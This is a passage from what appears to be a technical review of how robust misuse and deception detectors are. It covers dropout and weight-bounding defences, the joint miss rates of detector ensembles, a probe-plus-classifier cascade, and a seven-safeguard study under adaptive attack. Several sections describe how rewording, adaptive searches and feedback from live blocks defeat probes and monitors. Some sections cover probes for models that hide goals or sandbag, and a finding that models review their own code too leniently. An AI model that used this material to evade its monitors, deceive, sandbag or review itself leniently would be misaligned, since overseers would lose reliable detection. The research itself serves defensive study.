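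That conclusion applies better to accidental feature loss than to deletions chosen by an opponent. The test images had random deletions, as in dropout training, and the dropout rate was chosen using a validation set with the same amount of deletion. The comparison also changed the loss along with the training method, since only the worst-case method used the hinge loss. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation*, extended dropout to the hinge loss, so the two methods can be compared using the same loss.

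Random deletion also rarely removes related features together. If three words express the same idea, dropout at d = 0.5 removes all three from 12.5% of the examples that contain them. With ten such words, it removes all ten from about 0.1%. Someone who avoids the subject's usual vocabulary removes all ten every time. A worst-case opponent with K = 10 would delete the whole group if it contributed the most. Dropout that deletes groups of words as units would also remove them together. Both methods require the developer to guess in advance how many features will be missing.

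### Limiting the largest weight

Worst-case deletion, dropout and capped weights all push a linear detector towards more equal contributions. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measured the result by dividing the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, by the number of features times the largest weight:

evenness = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) / (n × largest |wⱼ|)

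The uneven detector has an evenness of 9/(5 × 5) = 0.36 and the even one has 9/(5 × 1.8) = 1. The minimum is 1/n, for a detector that uses only one feature. Evenness does not depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 8 instead of 4.5, the even detector would miss the harmful message after a single deletion, although its evenness would still be 1.

Whether even weights are the best defence depends on what the opponent can change. If the opponent changes the features by δ, the score changes by w·δ, and the largest possible drop follows from the limit on δ:

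- If the changes to all features may add up to at most c, the opponent spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, and the score drops by c times that weight.
- If the changed example must stay within a distance c of the original, the drop is c times the square root of the sum of squared weights.
- If every feature may change by up to c, all the weights matter, and the drop is c times the sum of their absolute values.

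Suppose the first feature of a harmful message has size 2 and the other four have size 1. The three sets of weights below all give this message a score of 9. The table shows how far an opponent can lower that score.

| Opponent's limit | 4.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25, then 1.125 four times | 1.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes add up to at most 1 | 4.5 | 2.25 | **1.5** |
| Distance of at most 1 | 4.5 | **3.18** | 3.35 |
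| Every feature changes by at most 0.5 | **2.25** | 3.38 | 3.75 |

Each set of weights is the best possible defence against one kind of attacker. The even weights do best against an attacker who changes only a few features. They do worst against one who changes every feature slightly, whereas a detector that ignores four of the features is protected because changes to those four don't affect its output.

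The measure of the opponent's changes and the matching measure of the weights are called dual norms. Demontis and colleagues drew on a theorem from robust optimisation that makes the connection between them exact for the hinge loss. If no set of weights classifies all the training examples correctly, training against the worst changes within a limit shared among all the examples is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Penalising the largest weight is therefore the right choice against an opponent who changes few features, and an ordinary SVM already suits an opponent whose changes are limited by Euclidean distance.

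Capping the weights also limits how far worst-case deletion can lower the score, because deleting K yes/no features reduces it by at most K times the largest weight. For two deletions, this bound is 10 points for the uneven detector, though the worst-case drop is only 6. For the even detector, the bound and the worst-case drop are both 3.6.

Small changes to every feature can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, trained an SVM to tell images of the digits 3 and 7 apart with 98.2% accuracy. When an opponent could change each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, accuracy fell to zero. Their defence described each image as a combination of small patterns called wavelets, kept only the 2% of patterns with the largest coefficients, and retrained the SVM on the simplified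 images. Accuracy under attack was then 1 to 4 percentage points below normal, depending on whether the opponent took the defence into account.

This indirectly supports using few features to defend against widespread small changes. Marzi and colleagues made the images sparse instead of the weights. The images were sparse only as combinations of wavelets, not as pixels, so the benefit depended on finding features in which they were sparse.

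### Spam, PDF files and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on spam and malicious PDF files. The spam filters used the 200 most informative words from a collection of about 75,000 emails. The PDF detectors counted 114 keywords for actions such as opening an embedded document, in files from a collection of about 11,500. In each of five runs, they trained SVMs with different penalties on 500 examples, then let an opponent who knew the weights change more and more words or keywords.

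The SVM with a penalty on the largest weight lost performance most slowly on both tasks, as the theory predicts. An SVM that penalised both the largest weight and the sum of the weights was reasonably robust while giving many features zero weight. On digits, the penalties that favour even weights again did better against changes to a few pixels, while an ordinary SVM did better against slight changes to many pixels.

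Of the PDF detectors, the SVM with the mixed penalty was harder to evade than the ordinary SVM, although its weights were less even. Attackers can easily add keywords to a PDF file, but removing them tends to break it, so the attacker in this test could only add them. Evenness counts all weights alike, including those on features that the attacker can't exploit.

The clearest numbers come from research on detecting Android malware. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a linear SVM that judges apps by yes/no features such as the permissions they request and the network addresses in their code. They used data on 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and kept 10,000 features. Their version of the SVM put an upper and a lower limit on every weight.

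Each detector's threshold was set to give a false positive rate of 1%. When an opponent with full knowledge of the detector could change two features per app, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60%. The version with bounded weights fell to that rate only after 15 changes. Its largest weight was 0.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, so the most effective single change lowered an app's malware score by a fifth as much. Without an opponent, it detected slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

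Demontis and colleagues also tried a method close to dropout. They trained 50 SVMs, each on a random half of the features, and averaged their weights into a single linear detector. This detector had the best detection rate when no one was trying to evade it, above 96%. Its largest weight was about 1, so an attacker's best single change lowered its score twice as much as it would with bounded weights. Training on random halves of the features evened out the weights, but less than limiting them directly did.

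Another of their tests shows that a detector can withstand accidental suppression of its features and still be easy to evade deliberately. They ran malware through a commercial tool that disguises an app's code without targeting any particular detector. Every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware, including the ordinary SVM, which two well-chosen changes could often defeat. A developer who tested only on the disguised apps would have had little reason to worry about uneven weights.

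Spreading weight evenly across features has a limit too. After enough changes, the malicious apps had nearly the same features as harmless ones, and no choice of weights could separate them. Bounded weights raise the number of changes an attacker needs, which matters only if changes are difficult. In malware they often are, because a careless change can stop the app from working. Rewording a prompt is much easier.

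Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether measuring evenness could replace these attack tests, which take far more computation. They measured how evenly the features contributed to a detector's decision on a given app, which also works for nonlinear detectors, and compared this with how well the detector held up when an opponent added features to that app. For four linear detectors, one of their evenness measures had correlations of 0.47 to 0.77 with robustness on apps from 2010 to 2012. On apps from 2014 to 2016, the correlations were 0.18 to 0.61.

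One app in their study shows how loosely evenness can be connected to the difficulty of evasion. On this app, a nonlinear SVM had an evenness of 0.26 by the formula above, and evading it took 31 added features. The SVM with bounded weights had an evenness of 0.53, about twice as high, but evading it took 39 added features, only about a quarter more. Evenness may help a developer choose which detectors to test, but it can't replace testing them.

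### Why activations are different from words

Melis and colleagues point out that their measures apply only to yes/no features and to opponents who change few of them. A probe's features are the entries of an activation, which are continuous numbers and nearly all non-zero. A concept can also be spread over many entries, so deleting one entry does not delete the concept.

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose an activation has four coordinates and represents two concepts, with the directions a₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½) and a₂ = (½, ½, −½, −½). A harmful message has one unit of each concept, so its activation is a₁ + a₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0). Both probes below give it a score of 2.

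| | Weights 1, 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness over coordinates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dropout penalty over coordinates, d = 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Score without the first coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Effective weights on the two concepts | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Score without the first concept | 0 | 1 |

Ranking the two probes by how evenly they weight the coordinates puts them in the wrong order, because the probe with perfectly even weights depends entirely on the first concept, while the probe that ignores half the coordinates uses both concepts equally. On this message, neither coordinate dropout nor deleting the first coordinate distinguishes the two probes.

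Dropout affects a concept even less when the concept is spread over more coordinates. If 4,096 coordinates contribute equally to a probe's score, dropout typically changes the score by 1/√4,096, or about 1.6%, at d = 0.5, and by 4.7% at d = 0.9. Such a probe could train on any number of damaged activations and never have to classify one without the concept. Coordinate dropout may still have the separate benefit of reducing overfitting, as it did for the Amazon reviews.

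The evenness of a probe's weights also depends on the choice of coordinates for the activations. A developer could rotate the coordinate system and the weights together, which would change the evenness but leave every score the same. In two dimensions, for example, the weights 1 and 0 have an evenness of 0.5, and after a rotation by 45 degrees they become 0.71 and 0.71, with an evenness of 1. This ambiguity hardly arises for a spam filter, because spammers change the words themselves.

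The dual-norm argument has the same problem because it starts from what the opponent can change, and someone who writes prompts isn't limited to changing a set number of coordinates. A rewording probably moves most coordinates a little, which resembles the case where every feature may change and evenly spread weights do worst. That case may be too pessimistic, though, because the writer can't choose those movements freely, unlike the theorem's opponent. The exact equivalence between penalties and worst-case training also fails when a probe can classify every training example correctly, as a probe with 4,096 weights and fewer training examples than that nearly always can.

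### What to delete instead

Deleting concepts from activations would fit the aim better. If the concepts' directions are perpendicular and training deletes each concept with probability d, the same derivation as for words gives the penalty

d/(1 − d) × [(z₁(w·a₁))² + (z₂(w·a₂))² + …]

where zₖ is the amount of concept k in the message and w·aₖ is the probe's effective weight on it. At d = 0.5, the penalty for the four-coordinate example is 4 for the probe that uses one concept and 2 for the probe that uses both. Worst-case deletion carries over in the same way, with an opponent who removes the K concepts that contribute most.

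Finding the directions is difficult because a developer needs a list of concepts and labelled examples of each. Training doesn't protect against the loss of a concept that isn't on the list. A direction also rarely captures only one concept. In the earlier example where most harmful texts were French, erasing "language" removed most of the harm signal from harmful French texts. A probe trained on such activations would learn not to rely on some of the evidence it should use.

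Deleting spans of text most closely imitates what a prompt's writer can do. Removing a sentence, or every word on one subject, changes all the coordinates and concepts that depend on it, without the developer having to know which they are. But the language model has to process every altered text again, whereas deleting coordinates or concepts reuses stored activations. Hase and colleagues used a version of span deletion to fix occlusion tests, training on extra copies with most of the tokens hidden. They hid the tokens at random, so the accuracy gain they found is better evidence about accidental loss than about evasion.

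Every version of the method assumes that the label is still correct after the deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues justify this for documents by noting that losing a few words rarely changes a document's topic, but whether a request is harmful can depend on one word. If training deletes "bomb" from "How to make a bomb" and keeps the harmful label, the detector learns to flag "How to make a", a phrase that begins many harmless requests. This is another form of the even detector's false-alarm problem, and a high dropout rate makes it worse.

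A developer could relabel such examples as harmless, but the training would then no longer teach the detector to recognise harm without the word. Examples that express a dangerous request in other words avoid both problems, but someone has to write them because deleting the word cannot produce them.

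## Do several detectors together remove the single point of failure?

A developer can run several detectors and rely on one to catch what another misses, instead of training a single detector to cope with a missing feature. This works to the extent that the detectors miss different inputs rather than the same ones (co-failure). If they all depend on the same feature, suppressing it defeats them all, and the extra detectors add compute and false alarms but little safety.

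### How often two detectors miss together

Let M₁ be 1 if the first detector misses a harmful input and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ the same way for the second detector. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by both standard deviations, and a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

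joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each detector misses 20% of harmful inputs, this becomes 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation of misses (r) | Joint miss rate | Chance that the second detector also misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct combined miss rate only in the first row. At a correlation of 0.6, the combined miss rate is 3.4 times the product. The second detector still lowers the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.136, but this is much less than the drop to 0.04 expected from multiplying.

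Misses can be correlated even when the detectors work in unrelated ways. Suppose a fifth of all attacks are hard to detect, and each of two detectors misses 80% of the hard ones and 5% of the others, independently within each group. Each detector misses 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20% of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 13% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the hard attacks are messages without a feature that both detectors use or requests that would be difficult for any detector.

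A low correlation between two detectors' misses can also be misleading. Both can't miss the same input more often than the better one misses, which limits the correlation when their miss rates differ. If one misses 20% of inputs and the other 2%, the correlation is at most 0.29, even if the first misses every input that the second misses.

### Three ways to combine detectors

One option is to flag an input if any detector does, in which case the system's miss rate is the joint miss rate. The system also raises every detector's false alarms, so each detector needs a stricter threshold to keep the total down. A second option is to average the scores and compare the average with one threshold. A third is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks every input and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more.

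The three rules fail on different inputs. Suppose a probe and a classifier give harmless inputs independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the developer allows a false positive rate of 0.1%. If either detector alone can flag an input, each needs a threshold of about 3.29. An average of two independent scores varies less than either score, so its threshold can be as low as 2.19. In the cascade, the probe sends the classifier any input it scores above 1.6, which is about 5.5% of harmless inputs, and the system then averages both scores and applies the threshold of 2.19.

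| Harmful input's scores (probe, classifier) | Either can flag | Average | Cascade, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged |
| 4 and 0 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| 0 and 6 | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |

Averaging catches inputs that get moderately high scores from both detectors. It can miss an input when an attacker has suppressed one detector's score, because that low score offsets the other detector's high one. The cascade has the more basic weakness that it misses everything its first stage misses, so that stage remains a single point of failure unless it flags inputs at a very low threshold. In the last row, the classifier would have flagged the input with high confidence, but it never received it because the probe had already passed it as harmless.

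### A probe paired with a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether different kinds of detector complement each other. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get a model to reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The detectors were a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a small text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a second text classifier about a third the size of the first. The researchers combined pairs of detectors by averaging their scores, and set each detector or pair to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

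The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let the fewest attacks through, substantially fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain, although that pair costs more to run. The probe was trained on the same examples as the classifiers, but its ranking of attacks by score differed more from the Haiku-based classifier's ranking than the other text classifier's did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals that complement those in the text classifiers.

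That explanation is plausible, because the probe reads the protected model's own activations, while each classifier processes the text with a separate network. But the correlation is between the detectors' scores, not their misses. The best probe let through only about 1.4% of the attacks, so the correlation mostly reflects how the detectors ranked attacks they caught. Two detectors could rank the caught attacks very differently and still miss the same few attacks.

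They also chose the weights in each average to minimise successful attacks on the test data, which makes the pairs look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the winning pair, since equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were a fixed collection, so no attacker had adapted them to the probe or the pair.

Cunningham and colleagues then built a cascade for production. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had found that a linear probe performs about as well as a classifier 2% of the protected model's size, with almost no extra compute, and works as a first stage. In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's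 score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Google's probes for Gemini can also pass doubtful cases to a language model.

Paid testers then attacked the complete system, as they had three earlier designs. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

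| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier averaged | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

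The reduction in compute is the best-supported result. The newest system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers. If the oldest design adds about 23% to the compute needed to run the protected model, as its original version did, the newest adds less than 1%.

The refusal rate was slightly higher than that of the cascade without a probe, and the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Comparing the newest design with the original system's 0.38% refusal rate exaggerates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the original had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Refusal rates also depend on how strict the operator wants to be. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5, asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s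 Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The testing is weaker evidence of safety than its scale suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If that system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The protected model, the target questions and the payments also changed between rounds, so comparing the rounds can't isolate the effect of adding a probe.

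Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Testers found no single attack on the production system that answered all eight questions in detail. Participants in the bounty programme had found none for the cascade of two text classifiers either, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also learned that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks past the classifiers. Such a bug disables every detector at once, however different their features are.

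An attacker who gets past all the detectors may still get a worse answer from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, under two attacks that disguised the request and the answer. The model normally got 74.2% of the questions right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. When all the detectors miss an attack, the harm can therefore be less than the joint miss rate implies. The gap between the two attacks suggests that this protection is unreliable, because attackers can look for disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

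### Seven safeguards under an adaptive attack

A study with many more safeguards found much less benefit from combining them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, protected a language model with seven:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable
- a statistical check for unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
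- a linear probe on a middle layer
- a linear probe on an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which runs the model on several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses.

An automated search that knew which safeguard it faced then tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. The main target was Vicuna-7B, and the second was Llama-2-7B. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than the Claude models in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a poorly protected main target because they needed safeguard failures to compare. Their three measures of diversity capture different things.

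Two safeguards share a vulnerability to the extent that the same requests succeed against both when the search attacks each one separately. The search can use a different prompt against each safeguard, so the joint miss formula doesn't apply. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values aren't evidence of strong dependence, because two separate runs of the search against Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise.

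Failures of the two safeguards in a pair were therefore not measurably more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard, but that does not make the safeguards independent. Much of the correlation came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as in the example with the hard fifth. After controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

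The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but the guard may still have tended to fail on the same requests as the others, because unequal miss rates limit how high a correlation can be. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard and 72% of the time against the likelihood filter, so the correlation between those two could be at most 0.11. The study found a correlation of 0.11, which means that nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter. The guard was useful because it seldom failed.

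Prompt-level co-failure, the second measure, is the quantity in the joint miss formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, produced by the searches. The guard model blocked 786 of them, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The failures of the filter and the early-layer probe therefore had a correlation of 1 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. A high correlation between two detectors that never flag anything doesn't show whether they use the same features.

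The third measure is how often attacks succeed against the full stack. The table compares this with a prediction based on the number of requests that succeeded against every member separately.

| Combination | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| The six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
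| Likelihood filter and token check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token check and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Combining the six weaker safeguards lowered the attack's success rate to 57%, from 65% against the best of them alone, but this was less than half of the predicted gain. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each of the six, as one would if they failed independently, gives about 14%. The product is a poor guide here because most of the six barely affected the attack, which succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard.

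The full stack was also nearly unusable. It refused 83% of the benign prompts in the benchmark and 398 of 400 in a second set. When each safeguard was tested alone, only 60% of the benchmark's benign prompts were refused by at least one of them. The extra refusals came from safeguards that changed how the model or the other safeguards behaved.

A probe can have a good AUROC and still give little protection under attack. The middle-layer probe separated harmful prompts from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts. On Vicuna, it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the search had adapted to it. On Llama-2, it blocked 48 of 100, but the search had succeeded on only one of those 48 requests without any safeguards, so the blocks prevented almost nothing. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart (AUROC 0.87) than at telling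 harmful prompts from benign ones (0.64), so it had apparently learned more about topic or source than about harm.

Even the guard model's strength depended on the attack. A second kind of automated attack, with about a thirtieth as many tries as the first, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model and 22% of the time with no safeguard, so the guard stopped very little of it. This comparison is rough, because searches against a safeguard started with prompts from the search against the unprotected model. But a developer who had tested only the first attack would have concluded that the guard model made the other six safeguards unnecessary.

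### What could reconcile the two studies

The most important difference is probably how strong the individual detectors are. Combining two detectors helps little if an attack already defeats each of them. If each misses 95% of attacks, both will miss about 90% even when their errors are independent. Five of Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards barely changed the main attack's success rate, whereas Cunningham and colleagues combined detectors that each caught nearly all the attacks in their collection.

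The probes also use different evidence. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes each read one layer and classify only the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads every layer and follows the response as the model generates it. An attacker can make a prompt look harmless, but the response must still contain dangerous information to be useful to the attacker.

Alternatively, the difference may come from the attacks. Anthropic's comparison of pairs used a fixed set of attacks, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's search adapted to each safeguard and could test candidate prompts against it. The middle-layer probe's fall from 89% to zero shows how much an adaptive search can matter. If so, the advantage of pairing a probe with a classifier would shrink once an attacker worked against both.

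Anthropic's paid testers did attack the complete system and had little success, which favours stronger detectors as the explanation. However, they had only ordinary access to the model and could not see the detectors' scores. Neither study reports how often a strong probe and a strong classifier miss the same attack when the attacker has adapted to both, and that number would settle the question.

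### Combining layers of the same model

A developer can also combine probes on different layers of one model, which takes very little extra compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, using a training set they built called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). It has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false.

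The dataset is designed to remove some of the usual shortcuts. Many transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and these cover all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply. Each label has the same number of transcripts, and length does not indicate the label. For the sources in which a model wrote its own lies, the dataset also includes text that the model did not write, so that a probe can't use authorship as a clue.

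One design trains a separate linear probe on each of six layers and averages the scores of those that fit the training data well enough. Two others read the six layers jointly. On simulated sabotage, all the designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the joint designs reached 0.98, while the averaged probes reached only 0.89. Some of that gap may come from the number of tokens read, because the separate probes read only the last token while the joint designs could read many.

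Averaging the scores of linear probes does not produce a new kind of detector. For two layers with activations x₁ and x₂,

½(w₁·x₁) + ½(w₂·x₂) = (½w₁, ½w₂)·(x₁, x₂)

The right-hand side is a single linear probe on one longer activation. The probe Cunningham and colleagues used is also a single weighted sum over all layers. It missed more attacks when it used fewer layers, so the additional layers provided useful evidence. But all the layers process the same text, so rewording the text can remove a feature from every layer.

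Probes and text monitors differ more from each other than probes on two different layers do, so a probe can sometimes catch a lie that a text monitor misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had no basis for distinguishing them. A probe that read the layers jointly separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

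The result was weaker for some models. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models with hidden goals, but only 0.63 for one that had learned to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that this model did not believe it had the goal when asked. If so, a probe for statements the model believes to be false would have nothing to detect, so it can't replace monitoring the model's behavior.

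### Training detectors to disagree

Members of an ensemble often share a fault because they learned from the same examples. In the simplicity bias research described earlier, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found that combining several ordinarily trained networks could fail to remove the bias, since each network may rely on the same simple feature. In 2022, researchers proposed three methods to prevent this by making the members differ during training.

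Teney and colleagues trained a set of networks on the same task and penalised them for responding to the same changes in the input. DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate") and D-BAT ("diversity by disagreement") instead use additional examples without labels. The members must agree with the labels on the training data but disagree with each other on the unlabelled examples. In D-BAT, the second member's additional loss on an unlabelled example is

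−log[q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)]

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the two members assign to "harmful". The quantity in brackets is the probability that the members would give different labels. If the first member says 0.9, the loss is 1.71 when the second also says 0.9 and 0.20 when the second says 0.1.

Suppose every harmful training example is in French and every harmless one is in English, and the first detector learns to recognise the language. A second detector is then trained to disagree with the first on unlabelled examples. If those examples include harmless French messages and harmful English ones, the second detector can disagree by learning to recognise harm. If they have the same correlation as the training data, a detector that recognises harm would agree with the first on every example, so the loss would push the second detector away from the right answer.

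*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed that the choice of unlabelled data matters a great deal. DivDis and D-BAT could do much worse when that data moved away from a range that suited the method. Disagreement was also not enough by itself, because the network's architecture and earlier training mattered too. Using the second-best choice of these instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

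These methods were also mainly meant to find one good classifier. DivDis trains several candidates and then uses a few labelled examples to choose among them. Keeping all the candidates as a safety ensemble, where any member can flag a message, would be a different use and would add false positives. A member trained to disagree with the others will flag some harmless messages simply because the others do not.

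### Letting the model review its own conversation

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Anthropic recently added, which works differently from both probes and separate classifiers. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

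On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier and count any conversation that both missed as harmless, so they don't show how often the two fail together. Since June 2026, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of diversity.

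Self-assessment also seems to depend less on particular training examples than a probe might. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) that Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and found almost no drop in how often self-assessment caught them. Detection rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate. These results fit a detector that relies more on the model's general understanding than on a few learned cues.

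Self-assessment is not fully independent of the model it checks. A prompt that misleads Claude while it writes an answer is still in the conversation when Claude reviews that answer, so it may mislead the review too. Models can also be lenient toward their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten language models as code reviewers and found that they rated code changes as safer and more correct when the changes appeared to be their own. They also approved insecure changes more often, especially when the code came from an earlier turn of the same conversation. Reviewing a conversation for misuse is a different task, but it also requires the model to judge its own earlier output.

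Anthropic uses self-assessment to review conversations afterwards rather than to block them. According to 凤凰网, using it as a live block reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. With a live block, attackers learn immediately which attempts failed and can keep rewording them until one works. If the flags stay hidden, Anthropic can collect them by account and investigate users with repeated high-risk flags. The detector then doesn't have to catch every attempt, because an attacker who gets past it once may still trigger it on another try.

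## Is it better to spread the decision or to choose better features?

Spreading a decision over many features or detectors protects against the loss of any one of them. However, some of those features may be spurious, so spreading can shift a detector's reliance from its best feature to spurious ones. Using only a few well-chosen features avoids this, but leaves fewer to fall back on if one is missing.

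Research on deception probes shows how much the choice of features matters. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading and sandbagging on safety tests. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe how they trained such probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the developer inserts the same statement of fact as the model's reply in both cases. The probe learns to recognise which prompt the model received. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

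A 2026 experiment tested how well deception probes transfer between three of the original study's datasets: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. It used five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. In the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-playing did especially badly on sandbagging, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273, which means they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Without those five tests, the average would be about 0.52, which is still close to guessing.

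Reversing the role-playing probes' scores would raise their AUROCs on sandbagging to between about 0.73 and 0.84. But a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them. Spreading the weights more evenly would not help if most of the features pointed the wrong way.

These results suggest that the datasets contain shortcuts. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging examples, although the 70B model had written the answers. The results don't refute the original ones, because the small models processed the 70B model's responses and the probes had different training data.

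### When spreading brings in spurious features

Suppose a detector has one sound feature and one spurious feature. In the training data, each equals 1 in harmful texts and −1 in harmless ones. The detector flags any text that scores above zero, and an attacker can lower the two features by a total of 1.5.

| Harmful text | Weights 2 (sound) and 0 (spurious) | Weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2, flagged | 2, flagged |
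| After the attacker's changes | −1, missed | 0.5, flagged |
| Spurious feature has the wrong sign | 2, flagged | 0, missed |

The even weights protect against the attacker but fail when the spurious correlation breaks. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this conflict for a linear model that predicts a number from normally distributed features. Only the sound features determine that number, apart from noise. When an attacker changes each example in the most damaging way, the average squared error is

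(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖w‖)²

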